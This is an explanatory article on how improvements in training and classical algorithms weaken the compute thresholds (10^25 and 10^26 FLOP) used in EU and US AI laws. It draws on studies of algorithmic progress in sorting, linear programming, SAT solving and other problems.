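# What decades of speedups in classical algorithms imply for compute thresholds in AI regulation

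## What is a compute threshold, and how can a better algorithm undermine it?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training an AI model above which a legal duty, presumption or prohibition applies. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written one into law, and several bills before the US Congress contain one. Lawmakers use these thresholds to separate a small group of highly capable general-purpose models from everything else. They reason that models trained with more computation can usually do more, including more harm.

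That reasoning assumes that the training method stays fixed. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation, and each one changes which abilities require more compute than the threshold, even though the law stays the same. Measurements of AI training only partly show how quickly this weakens a threshold and whether it happens gradually or in jumps. Older computing problems, such as sorting a list or factoring a large number, have a much longer record of the same kind of improvement.

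### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has traveled.

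One way to count the operations in a training run is to multiply the speed of its chips by how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American laws. Chips run well below their top speed in real training, so the run would take longer.

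The more usual estimate starts from the model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while the model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how the parameter should change in the light of the error costs about twice that, another 4. Hence:

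training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and by 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta published. This is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one.

Legislators choose which operations count toward a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of general data. They found that later adjustments usually added around 1% to the total, and downstream developers repeat them so often that re-measuring would be impractical. Legislators have mostly included more than pre-training. A recital of the EU AI Act adds fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and California's definition, as published by Counsel Stack, adds fine-tuning and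 reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results). These broader definitions have become more suitable because developers have moved much more of their compute into reinforcement learning since 2024.

### Where the lines stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first working threshold by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but the 10^26 figure remained in use.

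| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Transparency, safety framework and incident-reporting duties |
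| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | 10^26 | Duties of the same kind |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, effective January 2027 | 10^26 | Duties of the same kind |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | 10^26 | Federal duties for frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026, since revised | 10^26 in the July text | Federal oversight of development and deployment |
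| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senate bill | 10^26 | No deployment unless the developer complies with a federal evaluation program |

The European threshold is legally the least binding of these because a provider can rebut the presumption by demonstrating that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The American definitions don't allow this rebuttal, though California reserves its strictest rules for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. New York's act originally set a $100 million floor on compute cost and explicitly covered distilled models (small models that learn from the output of large ones). Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating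 the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Proposals in Congress use the same figure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development, so enacting it would replace some state rules but keep their threshold. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its oversight provisions as a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee on July 23. The bill's text, which Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at more than 10^26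 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by switching from floating-point to whole-number arithmetic. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification.

S. 2938 attaches the heaviest consequence to its compute threshold. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports a penalty of $1 million a day and a definition of deployment broad enough to include releasing an open-source system.

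### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators would rather know what a model can do than how much compute went into it, but they can test its abilities only once it exists and count its users only once it is on the market. Compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer must choose the model's size and the amount of data before buying or renting chips, and the formula above calculates training compute from those two quantities. The statutes rely on this early estimate. California's definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it counts the computing power the person intends to use as well as what the person has already used.

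Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model or the data. And since compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists much the same advantages as Heim and Koessler, and both works conclude that regulators should use a threshold to choose which models deserve a closer look, and something else to decide what happens next.

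Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, because several steps lie between the two. More compute lowers pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly enough that researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, to the relationship. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but ability improves much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such leaps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than to the models themselves, though this distinction may matter little to a regulator if the harm in question is also all or nothing. Ability is itself only a rough guide to risk, which also depends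 on who uses the model and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

### Three jobs for one number

A threshold can identify the leading developers, in which case the number reflects what the few best-funded companies are doing at the time. The history of 10^26 fits this reading. The Biden administration adopted it when no model on the market had crossed it, and the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it beyond that. In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold in S. 2938 as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier-class models and leaves out routine commercial AI. "Frontier" here means the most capable models at a given date, and the EU AI Act likewise defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models.

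A threshold can also flag a fixed level of ability, regardless of how capable other models are. Executive Order 14110 referred to models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, and the state laws address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. A model that can guide a novice through building a weapon remains just as dangerous after a rival releases a better one.

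A threshold can also cap what anyone may build. None of the four enacted laws does this, but the proposals of late 2026 come closer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast the abilities of companies' models grow, or limit the resources that go into building them (Hashim et al., 2026), and compute is the obvious resource to limit.

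American lawmakers have tended to justify a compute threshold by the absolute danger of the models above it, but to set it relative to the leading models. In 2023, no model on the market met either standard. Since then, the two standards have increasingly covered different models.

### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose a new training method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of 10. A developer can then use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that used to take 10^26. The model falls below a 10^26 threshold that was meant to cover it, a problem known as under-inclusion. In general, after a gain of G, a threshold of T no longer covers models that used to take between T and G × T FLOP, if developers train them with the new method.

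DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, gives an idea of the scale. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's total and about a third of the European threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's technical report, its base model scores higher than Llama's on most of the benchmarks compared. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better methods, because the two companies also used different data and DeepSeek ran the tests itself. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 was roughly comparable to a model almost four times over the European threshold, and it came out only five months later.

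A model can also improve after pre-training through steps that add little to its operation count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU and California include the compute used for these enhancements in the total, but that does not solve the problem if a step that adds 1% to the total brings the benefit of a tenfold increase. Distillation has a similar effect because the small model acquires much of what the large one learned, using a fraction of the compute. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing while answering a question, and training compute does not include that work.

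Growing budgets produce the opposite error, over-inclusion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites studies showing that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, a developer who keeps pace with the trend goes from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model past 10^26 in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A company whose model is far from the best of its day then has to meet requirements that lawmakers designed for a handful of leaders.

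Whether 200 covered models really amount to a failure depends on the job. If the threshold is there to find the leaders, it has plainly stopped working. If it flags a dangerous level of ability, and 10^26 FLOP was the right level to begin with, then 200 models above it are 200 models that need watching, and the length of the list is a reason to hire more inspectors. (Regulators may still learn that models of that size are safer than they feared, or society may build up defenses, and Heim and Koessler count both as reasons to raise the line.)

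A threshold meant to pick out the leading developers has to rise with their budgets, while one meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall as methods improve. No single schedule of revisions can do both, so a legislature that has not decided which purpose its threshold serves cannot tell whether a revision is overdue, or whether the number should go up or down.

Under-inclusion matters most when the threshold is a cap. If a reporting threshold misses a model, officials learn of it late, but if a compute cap misses one, a developer can lawfully build what the cap was meant to prevent. A binding cap also gives every developer under it a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, since they have no other way to advance. A direct limit on the growth of capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would require measuring capabilities.

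Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given risk, but they expect the shift to be gradual. They use this point to dispute Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The pace matters because an agency can keep up with a steady decline in the compute needed by revising its threshold every year or two, but can do little about a hundredfold gain that one company finds and puts to use a month later.

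### What a better algorithm can do to a count

Sorting is the easiest example for learning the precise terms computer scientists use to describe such gains. The problem is to put n items in order by comparing them two at a time. All the algorithms that solve it form one algorithm family.

The simplest sorting method takes the items one by one and compares each with those already in place until it finds the right spot. Doubling the number of items, n, doubles both the items to place and the items to compare each one with, so the work grows as n². Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. Each round of merging takes about n comparisons, and a list of n items can be halved only about log₂ n times, so the total grows as n log n. These growth rates are the algorithms' asymptotic complexity,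 which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors.

For a million items, an algorithm that takes n² steps takes a trillion, while one that takes n log n steps takes about 20 million, roughly 50,000 times fewer. At a million steps a second, the first runs for eleven and a half days and the second for 20 seconds.

The ratio grows with the size of the job, from about 100 for a thousand items to more than 30 million for a billion. Some gains in AI training also seem to be scale-dependent, meaning that their size varies with the amount of compute used. Anyone who tests a method with such gains on a small model can badly misjudge what it will do in a run near a legal threshold.

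Complexity leaves out the leading constant, the fixed number that multiplies the growth rate to give the actual number of steps. If each step of the n log n method takes ten times as long as a step of the n² method, its advantage at a million items shrinks to a factor of 5,000, which is still enormous. Below about 59 items, though, the n² method is faster, and practical sorting programs do switch to a simple method for short stretches of a list. With a large enough constant, an algorithm that is a landmark in theory may be faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever have, so it saves no time in practice.

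The last term is the lower bound, a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a given number of steps. A million items can stand in 1,000,000! different orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. Any method that sorts a million items by comparison must therefore sometimes make at least about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort never needs more than about 19 million, so no new comparison method could reduce that maximum by more than about 2.5%. A rule based on the number of comparisons needed would be permanently safe from a much better algorithm of this kind. The bound does not apply to methods that sort numbers by their digits, because they make no comparisons.

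No comparable floor is known for the compute needed to train a model to a given ability. One obstacle is that nobody has defined "a given ability" as exactly as sorting or factoring. Anyone can check whether a list is in order or whether factors multiply to the original number, so a researcher can compare an algorithm from 1950 with one from 2020 and be sure that both solve the same problem. Such comparisons are harder in AI training because the benchmarks change every few years and the data change along with the methods.

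The classical record is also longer. Computer scientists have worked on sorting and on linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints) since the 1940s, whereas measurements of efficiency in AI training cover little more than a decade. A record that short can easily miss rare events. If large shortcuts arrived at random, once every twenty years on average, a ten-year record would have about a 60% chance of containing none.

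## How fast have well-studied algorithms improved?

Until recently, claims about the pace of algorithmic progress were usually based on only one or two problems. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The council relied on the history of linear programming, and nobody knew whether linear programming was typical. To find out, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 algorithm families in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They found no typical rate. About half of the families had barely improved since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year.

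### Which problems the study covers

Sherry and Thompson looked at the courses of 20 leading computer science departments and chose the 11 subfields that overlapped most, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. From each subfield they took one textbook for each decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57 because some subfields are too young to have early ones. They counted a problem as a family if a textbook author considered it important and at least one research paper dealt with it directly, which excluded classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. The families include sorting by comparison, linear programming, matrix multiplication and integer factoring. They drew on more than 1,137 papers to find the algorithms, about eight per family.

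They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct answer to a precisely stated problem, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a map. This ruled out algorithms for finding the edges of objects in a photograph, because no definition settles which edges are correct. They also left out quantum algorithms, because the hardware to run them wasn't available, and methods that save memory or divide the same work among several processors.

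A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. The worst case is the input of a given size that takes the algorithm the most steps. A simple sorting method can quickly sort a list of n items that is almost in order but need about n² steps for a badly scrambled one, so the study records n². Sherry and Thompson chose the worst case because it requires no assumptions about the inputs people have, and because most papers report it.

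### From a growth rate to a yearly percentage

A change from n² to n log n has no size of its own until someone picks an n. Sherry and Thompson picked a thousand, a million and a billion. At each size they divided the number of steps the old algorithm needs by the number the new one needs:

improvement = steps of the old algorithm at size n ÷ steps of the new algorithm at size n

This is the classical counterpart of a compute-equivalent gain. Over t years it corresponds to a yearly rate of

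yearly improvement = improvement^(1/t) − 1

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, defines t as the number of years since the family's first algorithm, so years without progress lower the rate. Sherry and Thompson count years from 1940 at the earliest, because otherwise a problem studied by the ancient Greeks would show a rate near zero even if computer scientists had made great progress on it.

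The maximum subarray problem shows how the calculation works. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, such as a shop's daily gains and losses, the task is to find the stretch of consecutive entries with the largest total. The brute-force method adds up every possible stretch from scratch. A better method extends each stretch one entry at a time, so each new total takes only one more addition. Michael Shamos's method splits the list in half, solves each half and then checks the stretches that cross the middle. Jay Kadane's method goes through the list once, keeping a running total and restarting it whenever it drops below zero. The dates and growth rates below come from Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, part of the MIT group's online database.

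| Year | Method | Steps grow as | Steps for a million entries | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Brute force | n³ | 10^18 | 32 years |
| 1977 | Reusing the previous total | n² | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 1978 | Shamos | n log n | 2 × 10^7 | 0.02 seconds |
| 1982 | Kadane | n | 10^6 | 0.001 seconds |

For a million entries, the number of steps fell by a factor of 10^12 from the first algorithm in the family to the last. The study's data end in 2019, 42 years after the first algorithm, so the average improvement was about 93% a year (the 42nd root of 10^12 is about 1.93). The same calculation gives 39% a year for a thousand entries and 168% for a billion.

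The 93% yearly rate is an average, and the problem did not improve at that rate in any actual year. All the progress came between 1977 and 1982. No further improvement was possible in the next 37 years, at least by this measure, because any method has to read all n entries. The study's other yearly rates are also averages of this kind, so an algorithm family can have a high rate long after it has stopped improving.

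### Half stand still, a few leap

Sherry and Thompson could calculate rates of improvement for 110 of the families. In the other three, the formulas for the early and late algorithms weren't comparable. They compared these rates with hardware progress from 1978 to 2017, as measured by SPECint, a standard benchmark of processor speed. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, put the hardware gain at 50,000-fold since 1978, or roughly a third a year.

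| Input size | Median family's yearly improvement | Years for the median family to halve its steps | Families improving faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 3 | 43% |

The median is less informative than it looks because the families fall into two large clusters, one near zero and one above 1,000% a year, with fewer in between. Just under half are in the cluster near zero, so the median is only slightly above that cluster, and adding a modest number of stagnant families would lower it to almost zero. However, the draft divided the textbook problems differently, which gave 128 families, and its medians were the same 6%, 15% and 28%.

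The algorithm families that improved by more than 1,000% a year did so by moving from exponential to polynomial complexity. An exponential algorithm's work multiplies each time the input grows by one item. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares this to a combination lock. A patient thief could try all 10,000 settings of a lock with four dials, but not all the settings of a lock with 50. A polynomial algorithm's work grows only as a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³.

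Matrix chain multiplication is one of these families. The problem is to find the way of grouping a series of matrices, or tables of numbers, that takes the fewest multiplications. Every grouping gives the same result, but the amount of arithmetic can differ a good deal. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives an example with three small matrices, where one grouping takes 432 multiplications and the other 280. Three matrices allow only two groupings, but 20 allow nearly 1.8 billion and 100 allow more than 10^56, so checking every grouping soon becomes infeasible. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole showed how to find the best grouping of n matrices in about n³ steps, which is a million for 100 matrices, and in 1981 T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced the growth rate to n log n.

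Liu's thesis, which Thompson supervised, also helps explain why so many families have stopped improving, because it shows that most had little room left to improve. It compares the best algorithm in each of the same 113 families with the best lower bound proved by 2021. In 64% of the families, the algorithm's running time already grew at the same rate as the lower bound, and in another 15% the gap between the two grew more slowly than the input size.

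The 64% includes some problems whose algorithms could still become much faster in practice. Liu counts a problem as optimal if it is NP-hard, meaning that it almost certainly has no polynomial algorithm, and the best known method is exponential. But exponential algorithms can differ greatly in speed. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30 steps, while one that takes 1.1^n needs about 14,000. Some of the lower bounds also depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved when Liu wrote.

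The spread of improvement rates matters more for a compute threshold than the median rate. If a law lowered its threshold by 15% a year because algorithms in general improve at about that rate, the schedule would be wrong for most of the problems in the study, in some cases by many orders of magnitude. To set such a schedule, a legislature would have to know where AI training falls in the distribution, and it can't learn that from the textbook problems alone.

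### Why gains grow with the size of the input

The median in the table rises from 6% to 28%, although the algorithms and their dates stay the same, because an algorithm whose step count grows more slowly has a larger advantage at larger n, as merge sort did. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored point closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson report a 15-fold improvement for 100 points and about a 4 million-fold improvement for 100 million. Both figures match a reduction from n steps to log₂ n steps, which is a factor of n ÷ log₂ n.

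If an algorithm's work on an input of size n falls from n^a to n^b, the improvement is a factor of n^(a−b). Each thousandfold increase in n multiplies that factor by the same amount. Because the number of years is fixed, the yearly growth factor is also multiplied by a constant amount each time. For maximum subarray, where the work fell from n³ to n, the yearly factor is 1.39 at a thousand entries, 1.39² (about 1.9) at a million, and 1.39³ (about 2.7) at a billion.

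According to Sherry and Thompson, the median algorithm family overtakes hardware when inputs reach about 1.06 trillion items. They conclude that algorithms have mattered most in fields with very large datasets, such as data analytics and machine learning. That is a reasonable reading of their formula, but the formula applies the same n to every family, while in practice input sizes differ between families. For example, a billion entries is ordinary for a sorting job but far too many for a chain of matrices. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) quotes the programmer Rob Pike's rule of thumb that sophisticated algorithms are slow on small inputs and that inputs are usually small. Where Pike is right, the top row of the table is closer to what users experienced than the bottom row.

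A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without the input size at which someone calculated it.

### How far the measure can be trusted

#### Leading constants

Ignoring leading constants doesn't distort the study's results if algorithms with faster-growing and slower-growing running times have similar constants, because the constants cancel when one running time is divided by the other. If the algorithms with slower-growing running times tend to have larger constants, the study overstates progress.

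Only 11% of the papers reported an actual number of steps, so Sherry and Thompson counted the rest themselves, where they could, from the pseudocode (an informal outline of the program). Counting sort, for example, has complexity n, but its pseudocode loops through the list four times, so it takes 4n steps. This gave them figures for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including constants, such as the 4 in 4n, made almost no difference to the improvement at n = 1 million.

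The other 35% could be worse, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge, because a complicated algorithm is both harder to count and more likely to have a large constant. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 multiplies two N-by-N matrices in about N^2.376 steps instead of N³. For matrices with a million entries each, N is 1,000, and the formula gives a 74-fold reduction in steps. But Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of this algorithm or its successors, because the constants are so large. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) notes that every record growth rate up to then came from one general approach, which researchers call the "galactic method" after algorithms that are faster only on inputs too large to exist on Earth. The paper also offers a way to reduce the constants, perhaps enough to make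 some of these algorithms useful. For now, the measure counts progress in matrix multiplication that users never received, though the check suggests that such cases are a minority.

#### The starting point

Measuring each algorithm family against its first algorithm, which was often brute force, causes a larger distortion. In the maximum subarray problem, the n³ and n² methods both date from 1977, so hardly anyone can have relied on the slower one. Starting from the n² method cuts the family's annual improvement rate from 93% to 39% for inputs of a million entries. For a thousand entries, the rate falls from 39% to 18%, so the family no longer improves faster than hardware.

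The effect is far greater for the families at the top. Starting from Godbole's n³ method instead of brute force lowers matrix chain multiplication's rate at n = 1 million from above 1,000% a year to about 71%. That is still more than twice the hardware rate, but it puts the problem among the families in the middle. Nobody could ever have run the brute-force computation in the original comparison, so the 14% figure is best read as the share of problems that went from impossible to possible, and 1,000% a year means little as a rate of improvement for them.

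Sherry and Thompson record zero improvement when one exponential algorithm replaces another, because the computation is too large to do with either. This is sensible for a million items, but it can hide large improvements at sizes people care about. Checking every route through 20 cities in the traveling salesman problem means examining about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, while a method from 1962 needs roughly 400 million steps, about six billion times fewer. The rule gives no credit for that speedup, or for an exact solution for 85,900 stops mentioned by Li and colleagues, which took 136 years of processor time and some analysis tailored to that one case.

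The rule could affect about a fifth of the families. Liu lists 22 for which both the best algorithm and the lower bound are exponential. Most of them probably began with an exponential algorithm too. If so, perhaps two-fifths of the cluster near zero is there because of how the study counts improvement, whether or not researchers made progress.

#### The worst case

Measuring algorithms by their worst case can overstate or understate progress. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. The ellipsoid method of 1979, the first with a polynomial guarantee, is an immense improvement on simplex by the study's definition, even though it was slower in practice. Decades of engineering have made simplex programs faster, but the study doesn't count these gains because the worst case stayed the same. Running times on real problems include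 them, and can show a quite different rate of improvement.

Sherry and Thompson also generally exclude methods for special cases, such as multiplying matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This lowers the measured rate of improvement, because real problems often have such structure and programmers exploit it.

#### Textbook problems

Textbook authors choose problems that are useful for teaching, and a problem with an elegant, fast algorithm is more useful than one nobody has managed to solve quickly. This selection probably makes past progress look faster than it was across computing as a whole. Using textbooks from every decade reduces the bias somewhat, since a problem that seemed important in the 1970s stays on the list even if later authors dropped it.

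Looking forward, the bias is more likely to be toward underestimating progress in other fields. Liu points out that textbook problems have received an unusual amount of attention and so have less progress left in them. Sherry and Thompson's data show fewer improvements per decade after the 1970s. A younger field with few proven limits could improve faster than these algorithm families do today. Research on training large AI models is still young, and a rate averaged over several decades doesn't separate a field's early years from its maturity.

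### What the exact-only rule leaves out

Restricting the study to exact algorithms lowers the measured rate of improvement, because many users would accept a nearly correct answer in return for a large speedup. Li and colleagues measured how much this restriction omits by comparing the best exact algorithm with the best approximate one for each family in a slightly refined list of 118. They counted only approximate methods with a proven limit on their error.

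For 85% to 90% of the problems, approximation brought no noticeable speedup at any input size or error the researchers chose. Many of these problems had no approximate algorithm. A yes-or-no question, for example, can't be answered approximately. But a few problems gained more than 1,000% a year on top of the gains from exact algorithms. For one common version of the traveling salesman problem, a method that takes about n³ steps finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems could be solved in polynomial time once the researchers allowed some error.

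Including approximate algorithms would therefore barely change the median, but it would move several algorithm families from one end of the distribution to the other. It would also make the recent slowdown look milder, since work on approximate algorithms kept growing after progress on exact ones had peaked. It would still miss shortcuts that work well in practice but have no guarantee. Trained AI models also give approximate answers, usually without a guarantee, so they may resemble the methods Sherry and Thompson excluded more closely than they resemble sorting.

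Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems had gained a faster parallel algorithm, which divides a job among several processors, than a faster sequential one. Li and colleagues summarize the typical speedup as 10- to 100-fold on a personal computer and around a million-fold on a supercomputer. The study leaves out these speedups, although they greatly shorten the wait for an answer. That is correct for a compute threshold, because using ten times as many chips can finish a training run sooner but doesn't change the number of FLOP.

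Counting operations also leaves out memory use. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for the working memory that algorithms need, and found that nearly 80% of the 118 families had never improved. Operation counts have fallen much more often than memory use has. Many programs spend most of their time and energy moving data to and from memory, so halving the number of operations may reduce running time and energy use by much less than half.

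Rome and colleagues found that in 17% of the families, no single algorithm used both the fewest operations and the least memory, so programmers had to choose between the two. The maximum subarray problem had this trade-off from 1978 to 1982. Shamos's method of 1978 was faster than its predecessors but needed slightly more memory than the leanest of them, until Kadane's method beat both in 1982. The share of families with such a trade-off has risen by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. A compute threshold counts operations, not memory. If AI training offered the same choice, a developer could get below the threshold by using more memory and fewer operations, even if the run cost as much as before.

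## What do the programs people actually run show?

Worst-case growth rates don't reflect the speedups that programmers get from better shortcuts, tidier arithmetic and special handling of common cases. Researchers measure these speedups by timing actual programs, but they have done so for far fewer problems than Sherry and Thompson's 113 families, mainly in optimization, logic and games. In most of these fields, better software has contributed roughly as much as better hardware, and in some periods much more. The gains also look steadier than the leaps in the textbook record, although much of this is due to averaging over many problems.

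### Separating software from hardware

A 2020 program on a 2020 computer beats a 1990 program on a 1990 computer because both software and hardware have improved. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of software is to run both programs on the same machine. Running one unchanged program on an old machine and a new one isolates the effect of hardware. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) did both in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* for solvers, which are programs that find the best solution to an optimization problem. One component of the commercial solver CPLEX took the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions, and it ran about 20 times faster on a modern Intel chip than on an 870-megahertz Pentium III.

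A fuller design runs new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. When nobody can run the old programs, researchers estimate how much faster machines became and attribute the rest of the improvement to software, so any error in the hardware estimate carries over to the software estimate.

None of these methods fully separates hardware gains from software gains, because programmers write for the machines they have. A program from 2000 can't use all eight cores of a modern chip, so testing it on one makes some of the hardware's contribution look like an improvement in newer software. Graphics processors, which are also used to train AI models, make the separation harder because an algorithm's relative speed can depend on the chip. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019), a talk with additions up to March 2026, gives average times for 65 linear programs. PDLP, a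 newer method for very large problems, took 421 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 17 times as long as the fastest conventional solver, which took 25 seconds. A version of PDLP for graphics processors took 47 seconds, less than twice as long as that solver.

Old software also disappears. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider wanted the source code of a leading program from 2003, but its author had retired and the code seemed to be lost. Koch and colleagues found that they could go back only about 20 years.

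### Six fields in one survey

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered data on satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning to learn how quickly an AI might improve once its progress depended on better algorithms. In these fields, software gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, and progress looked fairly smooth from year to year. The comparison makes most sense on a logarithmic scale, so if hardware became 1,000 times faster, a software gain 100% as large would be another factor of 1,000, and one 50% as large would be a factor of about 32.

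The evidence behind this range is uneven. Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware, and the machine learning data tracked accuracy rather than speed. The physics examples came from a report arguing for more spending on simulations, so its writers had a reason to pick impressive ones. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50 to 100% figure "with low confidence".

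Grace's best data come from satisfiability competitions, in which programs try to find out whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers solve such problems to check chip designs, among other things. The organizers run all the programs on the same hardware. Grace compared 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted problem appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. After two years, the fastest program needed 35% less time on average, a speedup of about 24% a year.

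Individual problems varied widely around that average. Some took almost as long as before, others took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took two to ten times longer. Harder problems sped up more, with solving times falling by 24% a year for those that had initially taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% for those that had taken less than a second. The yearly reduction also varied between competitions, from 13% in 2007–2009 to 36% in 2009–2011, when the organizers also switched to a somewhat newer processor.

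### The 43-million-fold speedup

The President's council supported its 2010 claim about algorithms with a single production-planning problem. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming software of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

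*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what appears to be the same test. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, ran several versions of CPLEX on one computer to solve a problem with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version an hour and a half, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Software improvements alone therefore made CPLEX 43,500 times faster on this problem. The 82 years is a calculated figure rather than a measured one, obtained by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower machines.

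The software part of the famous figure is a real measurement, but of only one problem. Grace considers it very likely that someone chose the example because it showed a large speedup. A broader test supports that suspicion. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that software made a set of linear programs 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while machines became 1,600 times faster. The council's example gained about 13 times as much from software as the average problem.

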